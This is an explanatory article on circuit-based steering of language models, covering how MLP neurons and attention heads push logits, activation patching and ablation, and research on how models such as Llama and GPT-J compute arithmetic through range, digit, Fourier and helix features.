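# Steering language models through their circuits: promoting chosen answers and correcting errors

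## How neurons push a model towards an answer

Circuit-based steering is a way of changing a language model's answers by altering a few of its internal components while it runs. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers have found small groups of components with identifiable functions. In arithmetic, some raise the score of every number in a certain range, and others raise the score of every number with a certain last digit. Researchers can test these explanations by strengthening, weakening or switching off a component and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

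People run these experiments either to test an explanation of what a component does or to fix a model's errors. If a component promotes even numbers, forcing it on should produce more even numbers. An engineer who could find the components behind an error might be able to fix it without retraining the whole model. These aims need different evidence. A researcher can learn a good deal about a model's neurons by pushing it from a correct 136 to an incorrect 137, but this doesn't make the model better at arithmetic. Arithmetic is the most common test for both aims because the answers are easy to check.

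### From a prompt to the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that in Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is therefore four tokens long and its answer is one token, so the model produces the whole answer in one prediction.

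Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, which only add to them. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. Every component reads from the sum so far and adds its own vector to it.

Two kinds of component add vectors to the residual stream. One kind, the attention head, carries information from one position to another. At a given position, a head computes a "query" vector from the residual stream there and a "key" vector for that position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies another vector from each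 position by that position's weight and adds the sum of these weighted vectors to the residual stream. This is how information about 226 and 68 can reach the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce an answer.

The other kind is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer. It processes each position separately. Its units are called neurons.

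After the last layer the model rescales the final vector at the last position and takes its dot product with a separate output direction for each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If z_t is the logit of token t, then

P(t) = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z_w) over every token w in the vocabulary).

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The useful quantity is therefore the margin, which is the leading answer's logit minus that of a specific rival. A margin of 0.2 makes the leading answer e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as probable as the rival, and a margin of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable.

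A program outside the network then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The method determines what counts as a changed answer.

### What one neuron adds

The standard way of looking at a neuron goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treated an MLP layer as a collection of paired vectors. Each neuron i has a key k_i, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value v_i, which is what it writes. (These have nothing to do with the keys in an attention head. The field reused the word.) Call the vector that enters the layer x. The neuron's activation is a single number,

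a_i = f(k_i · x),

where f is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output is

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n.

The full formula also has bias terms, which are constants that the layer adds before and after the nonlinearity. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them. Newer models compute the activation in a more complicated way, but the second half of the computation is the same in all of them. The prompt determines how large a_i is, and v_i is fixed, so turning a neuron up adds more of the same vector.

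In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split the value vector's effect on the answer into two factors. The first is a static score, the dot product of the value vector with a token's output direction, which is the same for every prompt. The second is a dynamic coefficient, the neuron's activation, which is the same for every token on a given prompt. The product of the two is the neuron's push on that token. Anyone can therefore list the tokens a neuron favours without running the model, by sorting tokens by their static scores.

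To test whether such lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues showed graduate students the top thirty tokens for each of a sample of value vectors. In GPT-2, the students could assign about 37% of the top tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%. These results are clearly better than chance, but the students could not assign most of GPT-2's top tokens to any concept. They found the task hard, taking eight and a half minutes per vector on average, and may well have missed patterns.

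Some neurons affect a much more clearly defined set of tokens than the average neuron does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one that raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, presumably because they are years, and has little effect on most of the vocabulary. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A third raises the logits of all tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest. Neurons that promote a set of tokens become common after about the middle of the network, but neurons that suppress a set are more common in the last few layers. Steering therefore requires checking whether a neuron promotes or suppresses its tokens, because turning up a suppressing neuron makes them less likely.

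The size of the push follows from the way the model computes logits. Write r for the final residual stream at the last position and u_t for the output direction of token t. Before the dot product, the model divides r by a number s that measures how large r is overall. This step is the final normalisation, and it keeps the vector at a standard size. (It often involves subtracting an average and applying some learned constants too, but one can fold those into u_t.) The logit is then

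z_t = (r · u_t) / s.

Now raise the neuron's activation by d. The residual stream gains d times v, and if nothing else changes, the logit of token t changes by

d (v · u_t) / s.

For example, suppose v · u_t is 0.75 for every even number and 0 for every odd number, and s is 3. Raising the activation by 2 then adds 2 × 0.75 / 3 = 0.5 to the logit of every even number. Real neurons are less uniform across their sets, but this simplification is good enough to reason with.

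"If nothing else changes" covers two assumptions. The first is that later layers do not react to the neuron's push. Only the final normalisation follows a neuron in the last layer, but a neuron in the middle of the network feeds every later attention head and MLP layer, which can amplify the push or cancel part of it. Some of the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe work mostly through later layers. Their value vectors encode intermediate features and hardly favour any answer directly, so the formula would miss most of their effect.

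The second assumption, that s stays fixed, is less reliable than one might expect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested it on the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. For each head, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, measured how much the correct token's logit changed, and compared this with the estimate that holds s fixed. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without the normalisation, the discrepancy was exactly zero, so changes in s caused all of it. A single neuron usually writes less than a whole attention head does, so its error is probably smaller, but this is less reassuring when an experimenter pushes fifty neurons hard at the same time.

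After the push, each token t has the logit (r · u_t + d v · u_t) / s′. Because the new divisor s′ is positive and the same for every token, it affects the size of the gaps between logits but not their order. A wrong guess about s therefore gives the wrong probabilities but still correctly predicts which token ranks first, at least in models that add no constant after the division.

A few neurons seem to act only through s. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the final layer of a medium-sized GPT-2. Its value vector is unusually long but lies almost at right angles to the output directions, so by the formula it should have almost no effect. When they fixed its activation at increasingly high values, s rose sharply, the logits drew closer together and the model's predictions became less confident, but the ranking of the true next token hardly changed. Neurons of this type shift a lot of probability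 while changing almost no top answers. Baroni and colleagues later silenced such neurons in their model without normalisation, and this no longer affected its predictions.

### Finding the parts and changing them

GPT-2's smallest version has about 36,000 MLP neurons and larger models have far more, so researchers need to find the ones that matter for a given task. They call the resulting collection a circuit, though definitions vary. Nikankin and colleagues define it as a minimal subset of connected components that performs the computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sparse graph whose nodes are individual units and whose edges are causal influences between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest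 such collection. It is therefore safer to define a circuit as a subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task, without assuming that it is minimal or that it accounts for behaviour on other tasks.

The usual measure of "accounts for" is faithfulness. Keep the circuit running, replace everything outside it with average activations, and compare the score that survives with the score of the intact model:

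faithfulness = (score of circuit alone − score with everything averaged out) / (score of full model − score with everything averaged out).

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model on that score.

Replacing activations in this way is one form of ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the component's average over some collection of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda think mean ablation is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation and may be a value that the component rarely takes. Both methods give only a rough idea of what a component does. If ablating a component ruins the model's arithmetic, the component may have been adding numbers, or it may have been doing something much more general, such as detecting that the text contains digits.

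Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". She runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". If the balance shifts towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The patch does not pick up components that behave the same way on both prompts, such as those that handle English grammar or the fact that the question is about a place. This selectivity is the purpose of the method, but it also limits the method to finding what differs between the two prompts.

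The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a prompt with the wrong answer into a run that would have gone right tests whether the component is necessary, while copying from a right run into a wrong one tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy case. If the answer appears only when components A and B both work, breaking either one ruins it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, breaking A does nothing because B still produces the answer, and a careless experimenter would conclude that A is idle. So finding no damage after a knock-out does not show that the component does no work, and finding heavy damage does not show that it could produce the answer by itself.

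Researchers can also patch units other than neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers often train a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large set of directions and approximates each of the model's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few of them. The approximation never quite matches the original vector. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature. Like a neuron, it has an activation and an output vector, and an experimenter can turn it up or down. Arora and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are often unnecessary. On a grammar benchmark, they found that circuits made of plain MLP neurons were as small and as faithful as those made of features.

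Steering means changing a model's activations to get a different output, rather than to diagnose the model. The weights don't change, so the original behavior returns as soon as the experimenter stops. She can add a fixed amount to an activation, multiply it, or set it to a chosen value. The dose is the size of this change.

Geva and colleagues ran an early version of this in 2022. They read through the token lists of GPT-2's value vectors, picked ten that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank" (which took less than five minutes), and held their activations at 3, a high value for that model. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they used an automatic toxicity grader to choose the ten vectors, the share fell only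 to 52.7%, so most of the reduction depended on which neurons they chose.

A more common way to steer a model doesn't require finding a circuit. It uses two sets of prompts, such as polite ones and rude ones. Averaging the residual stream at some layer over each set, then subtracting the second average from the first, gives a vector. Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the residual stream pushes the model towards the first set. This can be done without knowing which neurons or heads produced the difference. However, the vector also contains any other differences between the two sets, such as length or topic, and every later component that reads from that layer receives all of it. Circuit-based steering first identifies particular components, through patching or a similar method, and then intervenes only on those.

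An intervention is circuit-based if the experimenter used knowledge of the circuit to choose where to intervene, though it may use the same arithmetic as an intervention that isn't. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to turn answers ending in 6 into answers ending in 7. They used averages to decide how far to push, but pushed only neurons they had already singled out.

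### Boosting a set of answers

Most of the neurons discussed here promote a set of answers rather than a single one. It is therefore useful to know what happens when an intervention adds the same amount b to the logit of every token in a target set S and leaves all other logits unchanged.

Let A be the sum of e^(z_t) over the tokens in S, and B the same sum over all the others. Before the boost, the probability that the answer falls in S is P(S) = A / (A + B). The boost multiplies every term in A by e^b and leaves B untouched, so the new probability is e^b A / (e^b A + B). Dividing top and bottom by A + B gives

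P′(S) = e^b P(S) / (e^b P(S) + 1 − P(S)).

The boost multiplies the odds that the answer lies in S by e^b. The probabilities of all tokens in S change by the same factor, so their ratios to each other stay the same. The ratios among tokens outside S also stay the same.

Watermarking, a technique for making machine-written text detectable, also works by adding to the logits. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) adds a constant to the logits of a "green list" of tokens at each step, so that green tokens appear more often than they would by chance. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) gives the softmax for the general case, in which each green token may get a different boost. This case includes a neuron that raises the logits of some even numbers more than others.

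To illustrate the formula, suppose a model is given "226 − 68 =", whose correct answer is 158, and only three candidate answers have more than a negligible probability. Their logits, invented for this example, are 2.2 for 157, 2.0 for 158 and 1.6 for 168. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, so with greedy decoding the model wrongly answers 157.

Adding 0.5 to the logit of every even number raises 158 to 2.5 and 168 to 2.1, while 157 stays at 2.2. The probabilities are now 0.31 for 157, 0.41 for 158 and 0.28 for 168, so the model answers correctly. The formula gives the same total for the even numbers, since P(S) was 0.58 before the boost and e^0.5 is about 1.65, which makes P′(S) 0.69. The ratio of 158 to 168 stays at roughly 60 to 40, so no boost to all even numbers, however large, could lift 158 above a probability of 0.60.

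To get further, the model needs other sets. Add 0.5 to every number from 150 to 160, and then 0.5 to every number that ends in 8:

| Answer | Invented logit | Probability at the start | After boosting even numbers | After also boosting 150 to 160 | After also boosting "ends in 8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 2.2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 158 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 168 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

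Each set also includes wrong answers. The logit of 157 rises by 0.5 because it lies in the range, and the logit of 168 rises by 1.0 because it is even and ends in 8. Only 158 is in all three sets, so its logit rises the most, by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues propose that real models do arithmetic in roughly this way, with many neurons that each follow a crude rule and add a little to the logit of every answer that fits it.

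The boost of 0.5 worked in the example because the logit of 157 was only 0.2 above that of 158. In general, a boost to S puts a member of S ahead of a leader outside S only if b is larger than the gap between their logits. If 157 had a logit of 4.0 instead of 2.2, repeating the first step would still raise the probability of 158, from 0.11 to 0.16, but 157 would keep 0.73 and the model would give the same wrong answer. If the leader is itself in S, no boost will help, however large, because the leader receives it too.

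This is the difference between changing a token's probability and changing the answer, and it accounts for a good deal of confusion over how large an effect is. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. By the softmax formula, a token at 0.15% rises to about 1.1%, and a token at 14% rises to about 55%. Accuracy under greedy decoding is even less proportional to the change in logit, because the answer changes only when another token overtakes the most likely one. One neuron among fifty can therefore look decisive merely because it was the last one needed to reach that threshold. Sampling has no such threshold, so the first step in the example would raise the share of runs that end in 158 from about 35% to 41%.

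For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda, as well as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), recommend tracking the logit difference, which grows in step with what the components write and shows partial progress. But it can also mislead, because the margin between a right answer and a wrong one may improve either when the right answer rises or when the wrong one falls. An intervention that damages the model and flattens all its predictions will lower whichever answer was ahead. If that answer was wrong, the damage looks like an improvement, so the two logits need checking separately.

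The example also relied on the experimenter choosing to boost even numbers. Boosting odd numbers by the same amount would have raised 157 from 0.42 to 0.55 and reinforced the mistake. Even numbers were a good choice because the right answer, 158, is even, and the experimenter had to know something about the answer to know that.

A person can choose which neurons to boost without knowing the whole answer. For 226 − 68, the answer must be even because both numbers are even, the last digits show that it ends in 8, and rounding to 230 − 70 puts it near 160. But each of these shortcuts does part of the subtraction outside the model. Only one number between 150 and 160 ends in 8, so a person who supplies that range and last digit has supplied the answer, and the model only has to print it. This type of experiment can show that the neurons can move the output where the theory predicts. For a model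 to get more problems right when nobody has worked them out beforehand, the choice of what to boost has to come from either a simple rule applied to the question or a signal inside the model that is right more often than the model's answer.

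## Knock-out and patching studies of arithmetic

Early work traced arithmetic through whole layers rather than individual neurons. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They recorded one layer's output at one position as the model processed a question, then patched it into the model's run on a second question with the same operation but different numbers. They measured how far this moved the probabilities from the second question's answer towards the first's.

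The large effects were in the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers and, at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. This suggests that the early layers process each number at its own position, attention carries information about the numbers to the last token, and the late MLP layers compute the result there.

The patch alone can't establish that last step, because changing the numbers also changes the answer. A late layer might show a large effect only because it still holds a copy of the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that share an answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLP layers at the last token had accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers, measured on a logarithmic scale. With the answer held fixed, their share fell to 4.4%. The attention layers with the largest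 effects stayed roughly the same. So the late MLP layers carry information about the result, and the attention layers carry information about the numbers.

To check whether the late layers were only outputting a number rather than doing arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J questions of the form "Paul has 3 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", which only require copying a number from the prompt. The late layers' share was 8.7% on these questions and 4.2% on factual questions, such as those about capitals. In a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, their share on sums with three numbers rose from 13.5% to 24.7% after training raised the model's accuracy on them to about 40%.

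These experiments show where the calculation happens, but not how it works, because a layer that writes the result could use a lookup table or an exact method of addition.

### From layers to neurons

Nikankin and colleagues took up the question in Llama3-8B, with bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and no worked examples in front of them. They used only prompts that the model already answered correctly. For each one they picked a second prompt at random with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched components from the second run into the first. If r is the original answer (158) and r′ the answer to the other prompt (38), the score for a component is

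E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

where P is the probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. Suppose a patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and triples that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The first term is 2, the second is 1, and E is 1.5. The score measures relative changes, so here a movement of 0.002 counts for twice as much as a movement of 0.40. That would be worrying if the choice of components depended on it, but Nikankin and colleagues also tried the measure on logits and found that the same components came out on top.

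Very few attention heads matter, and three of them matter for all four operations. At the last position, the equals sign, one of the three reads only from the first number, one only from the operator and one only from the second number. When the experimenters stopped earlier heads from mixing information from other tokens into those positions, the circuit worked as well as before. The heads therefore deliver the parts of the problem separately, and the model combines them only at the equals sign. Consistent with this, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal vectors succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

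A circuit of these heads plus the MLP layers had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Scores for individual operations ranged from 0.90 for multiplication, which needed 20 heads, to 0.98 for subtraction, which needed six. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as accounting for 96% of the model's performance, but it doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the problems right. Their faithfulness formula uses the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit, and this ratio can be high even when the model answers incorrectly. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95, but greedy decoding gives the wrong answer.

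The circuit at this stage still contained entire MLP layers. Nikankin and colleagues next patched each neuron in the later layers separately, ranked the neurons by effect, and replaced the low-ranking ones with their averages. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Over 16 layers this makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. (They treated the four operations as separate circuits, because many of the important neurons differ between them.)

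### Matching neurons to rules

To find out what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, for all numbers from 0 to 300. Many plots showed obvious stripes, bands or grids. From these they drew up a list of rules that a neuron might follow:

- A range rule covers prompts in which the result, or one of the operands (the two numbers in the problem), lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
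- A remainder rule covers prompts in which the result or an operand leaves a given remainder on division by a small number. Parity, whether a number is odd or even, is the case of division by two.
- A digit-pattern rule covers results or operands with particular digits in particular places, for example a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- The remaining rules cover prompts with two identical operands and, for division only, prompts whose result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers.

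A program then compared every neuron with every rule. For example, 4,216 subtractions of numbers from 0 to 300 fit the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". To test a neuron against this rule, the program ranked all subtraction prompts by how strongly the neuron promoted the correct answer, measured as the neuron's activation times the static score that its value vector gives to that answer. It then counted how many of the top 4,216 prompts fit the rule. If the fraction was above 0.6, which here means at least 2,530 prompts, the neuron got the label. For rules about a single operand, the program ranked prompts by activation alone, because a neuron that responds to one operand need not promote the answer directly. A neuron could get several labels.

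By this test, 91% of the top neurons follow at least one rule, though passing is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. About 9% of subtraction prompts have results between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that range would score about 0.09, and a score of 0.6 is strong evidence. But about half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron that ignores parity would score about 0.5 on that rule, and one with a mild preference for even numbers could pass. The program also tries many rules on each neuron, which raises the chance of a false match. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent labels, so they chose the threshold by estimating the false matches by hand.

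Some of their example neurons show how well the labels fit:

| Operation | Labels | The ten numbers that the value vector favours most |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Result from 240 to 270; result from 250 to 300; tens digit of result is 5 | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250, 257, 252, 251, 258, 259 |
| Subtraction | Result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608, 768 |
| Multiplication | Result from 150 to 180; result even | 170, 162, 171, 169, 17, 156, 160, 16, 785, 168 |
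| Addition | First operand from 0 to 50; either operand from 0 to 100 | 922, 169, 322, 258, 873, 753, 129, 852, 41, 33 |

The first two neurons have the clear patterns an experimenter would hope for. The multiplication neuron's pattern is less clear. One of its labels is "even", but 171 and 169 are among the numbers it promotes most, so turning it up would also promote some odd answers. The last neuron's numbers have no visible pattern.

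Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to both operands together and its value vector favours the matching results. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand and writes information for later layers to use. The difference matters for steering because the list of numbers a neuron favours predicts the effect of amplifying the neuron only if it is a direct heuristic.

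### Switching the neurons off

Nikankin and colleagues ran two knock-out tests to check whether the model uses a neuron to apply the rule its activity matches, because the match alone doesn't show this.

In the first, they switched off all the neurons with a given label by setting their activations to zero. They measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and, as a control, 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, on the prompts that fit, and usually by less on the others. This difference rules out the explanation that these neurons support arithmetic in general and that removing them damages every sum equally. It also shows that the harm doesn't come only from zero being an unnatural activation, since that effect should not depend on whether the prompt fits the rule.

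Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining 66%. Some neurons do not respond to many of the prompts that their rule covers. Every prompt also fits several rules, so the other groups of neurons still promote the right answer after one group is knocked out.

The second test removed several groups of neurons at once. For each prompt, the experimenters worked out which rules its operands and correct answer satisfy, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules, up to a fixed number. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules the prompt doesn't satisfy. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons. Both conditions remove the same number of important arithmetic neurons, so the number removed can't explain the difference. The result held in Llama3-70B and, less strongly, in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In a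 similar test on copies of the Pythia model saved at different stages of training, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in all of them.

This is good evidence that the labels capture something real, and that the model depends on many small contributions rather than a single main component. But the experimenters used the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove, so the procedure can't simply be reversed to fix errors.

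### A search for remainder neurons

The earlier example of boosting all even numbers assumed that a model has neurons that do this. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons of this sort, and how many there are of each kind, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each neuron and each sum, they computed an attribution score instead of using the neuron's activation. This score is a gradient-based estimate of how much the neuron contributed to the model's leading logits. They then measured how well the score separates, for example, sums ending in 7 from all other sums. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen sum ending in 7 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sum that doesn't. A neuron unrelated to the property gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1, or 0 if it works in the opposite direction.

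For each of the ten possible last digits they found at least one neuron above 0.9 or below 0.1. The best one for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. When they repeated the search for remainders on division by other numbers from 2 to 9, they found almost nothing:

- For division by 2 there was a single neuron, which promotes odd sums when its activation is positive.
- For division by 5 there was a single neuron in the last layer, which has a negative effect when the sum is not divisible by 5.
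- For 3, 7 and 9, every neuron stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to chance.
- For 4, 6 and 8 the scores were somewhat higher but generally below 0.8. The one exception was the odd-sum neuron turning up again under division by 4.

Neurons for the tens digit were fairly common but noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum instead of the digit.

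An experimenter who wants even answers from this model may not find a group of "even" neurons to turn up, but she could turn up the neurons for sums ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead. These would not qualify as parity neurons in the search. A neuron that contributes equally to every sum ending in 4, and nothing to any other sum, scores only 0.6 as a detector of even sums, because it contributes nothing to four-fifths of them.

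Nikankin and colleagues' labels include remainders on division by 8 and 13, but this does not necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' findings on addition. Those examples come from subtraction and multiplication, with operands up to 300, and the labelling test requires an overlap of only 0.6. The two groups also measured different things, since a neuron can respond to a property without contributing much to the answer. Arora and colleagues' attribution scores are estimates, which they did not check by switching these addition neurons off.

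### Waves

Other work describes arithmetic in terms of waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of new ones right. They then arranged each layer's contributions to the logits of all the number tokens in numerical order, and used a Fourier transform to break them into waves of different periods. A wave with period 2 alternates from one number to the next, so it favours either all the even numbers or all the odd ones. A wave with period 10 favours one last digit, and a wave with a period in the hundreds favours a broad range of numbers. Apart from the long waves, only a few stood out, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

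A sum of such waves can pick out a single answer. For 36 + 59 = 95, suppose that the model adds four waves of equal height that all peak at 95, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The equal heights are invented for illustration. The contribution of a wave with period T to the number n is cos(2π(n − 95)/T), which gives:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
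| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short waves clearly rule out 94 but don't separate 95 from 85. The long wave separates those two, by a small margin. None of the waves separates 95 from 195, so the model also needs information about overall size. Zhou and colleagues describe this pattern in GPT-2-XL, where long waves approximate the answer and short waves determine its remainder.

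They tested it by filtering either the long or the short waves out of the layers' outputs, knocking out a pattern instead of a neuron. Removing the long waves from the attention layers did no harm, and neither did removing the short waves from the MLP layers. They concluded that in this model the MLP layers mostly estimate the answer's size and the attention layers mostly compute the remainder.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that these waves are significant but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism, and note that Zhou and colleagues had trained their model specifically on addition. That training alone doesn't explain the waves, because Zhou and colleagues also found them in pre-trained models without it. When they trained the same network on addition from scratch, it didn't develop the waves and was less accurate. *A Geometric Calculator*, by the interpretability company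 Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B uses the same features to calculate with months. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

### A helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how models represent numbers. If a model stores a number as the position of the hand on a ten-hour clock, then 6, 16 and 36 all point the same way. They proposed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B store every number from 0 to 99 on four such clocks, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also as a position on a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix. It describes a number *a* with nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for each of the four periods *T*.

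Addition then becomes rotation, with each step of 1 on the ten-hour clock turning the hand 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees, the same position as 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees, the same position as 9. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The model has to do this on all four clocks and also add the positions on the line. In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, a few attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

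In their main test, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's vector for that number with one built from the nine helix values of the right number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average at the best layer. Patching in the model's actual vector raised it by 8.34, and a standard nine-number summary of that vector, chosen to preserve as much of its variation as possible, raised it by 6.13. So the helix keeps most of what the model uses for addition, and more than a generic summary of the same size. In a knock-out test, removing only the helix directions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

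The helix also did well on subtracting a fixed number, but the generic summary did better on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation "x − a = 0". Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models may use additional structure for those tasks.

### A sum in two parts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in commercial use, computes 36 + 59. They used learned features, which are closely related to sparse autoencoder features, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other works on last digits, where a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they select 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The size estimate can be off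 by almost five in either direction without changing the answer.

This closely resembles the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL, and it also resembles the range and last-digit neurons in Llama. Arora and colleagues ran their search partly to see whether ordinary neurons contain the same kinds of features, and they found both kinds.

### What each account would have an engineer boost

Suppose an engineer wants to change a model's answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 96. The accounts lead her to different places.

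To change a model's answer from 95 to 96, a researcher going by Nikankin and colleagues' account would strengthen direct heuristic neurons that promote 96 but not 95, such as neurons for results ending in 6. She would leave the range neurons alone, since most of them promote both numbers. Going by Lindsey and colleagues' account, she would do much the same with features, suppressing "ends in 5", strengthening "ends in 6", and leaving "near 92" unchanged.

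If a model represents numbers on a helix, increasing a number by one would mean rotating the period-2 component by 180 degrees, the period-5 component by 72, the period-10 component by 36 and the period-100 component by 3.6, and moving the linear component one step. Turning up one neuron reproduces only part of this coordinated change in the residual stream.

The wave account allows an intervention that needs no target answer. Making the period-2 wave taller widens the gap between odd and even numbers in favour of whichever parity the model has already computed. This could correct some errors if the model tends to get parity right and other things wrong, but when the parity is wrong, it makes the mistake harder to correct.

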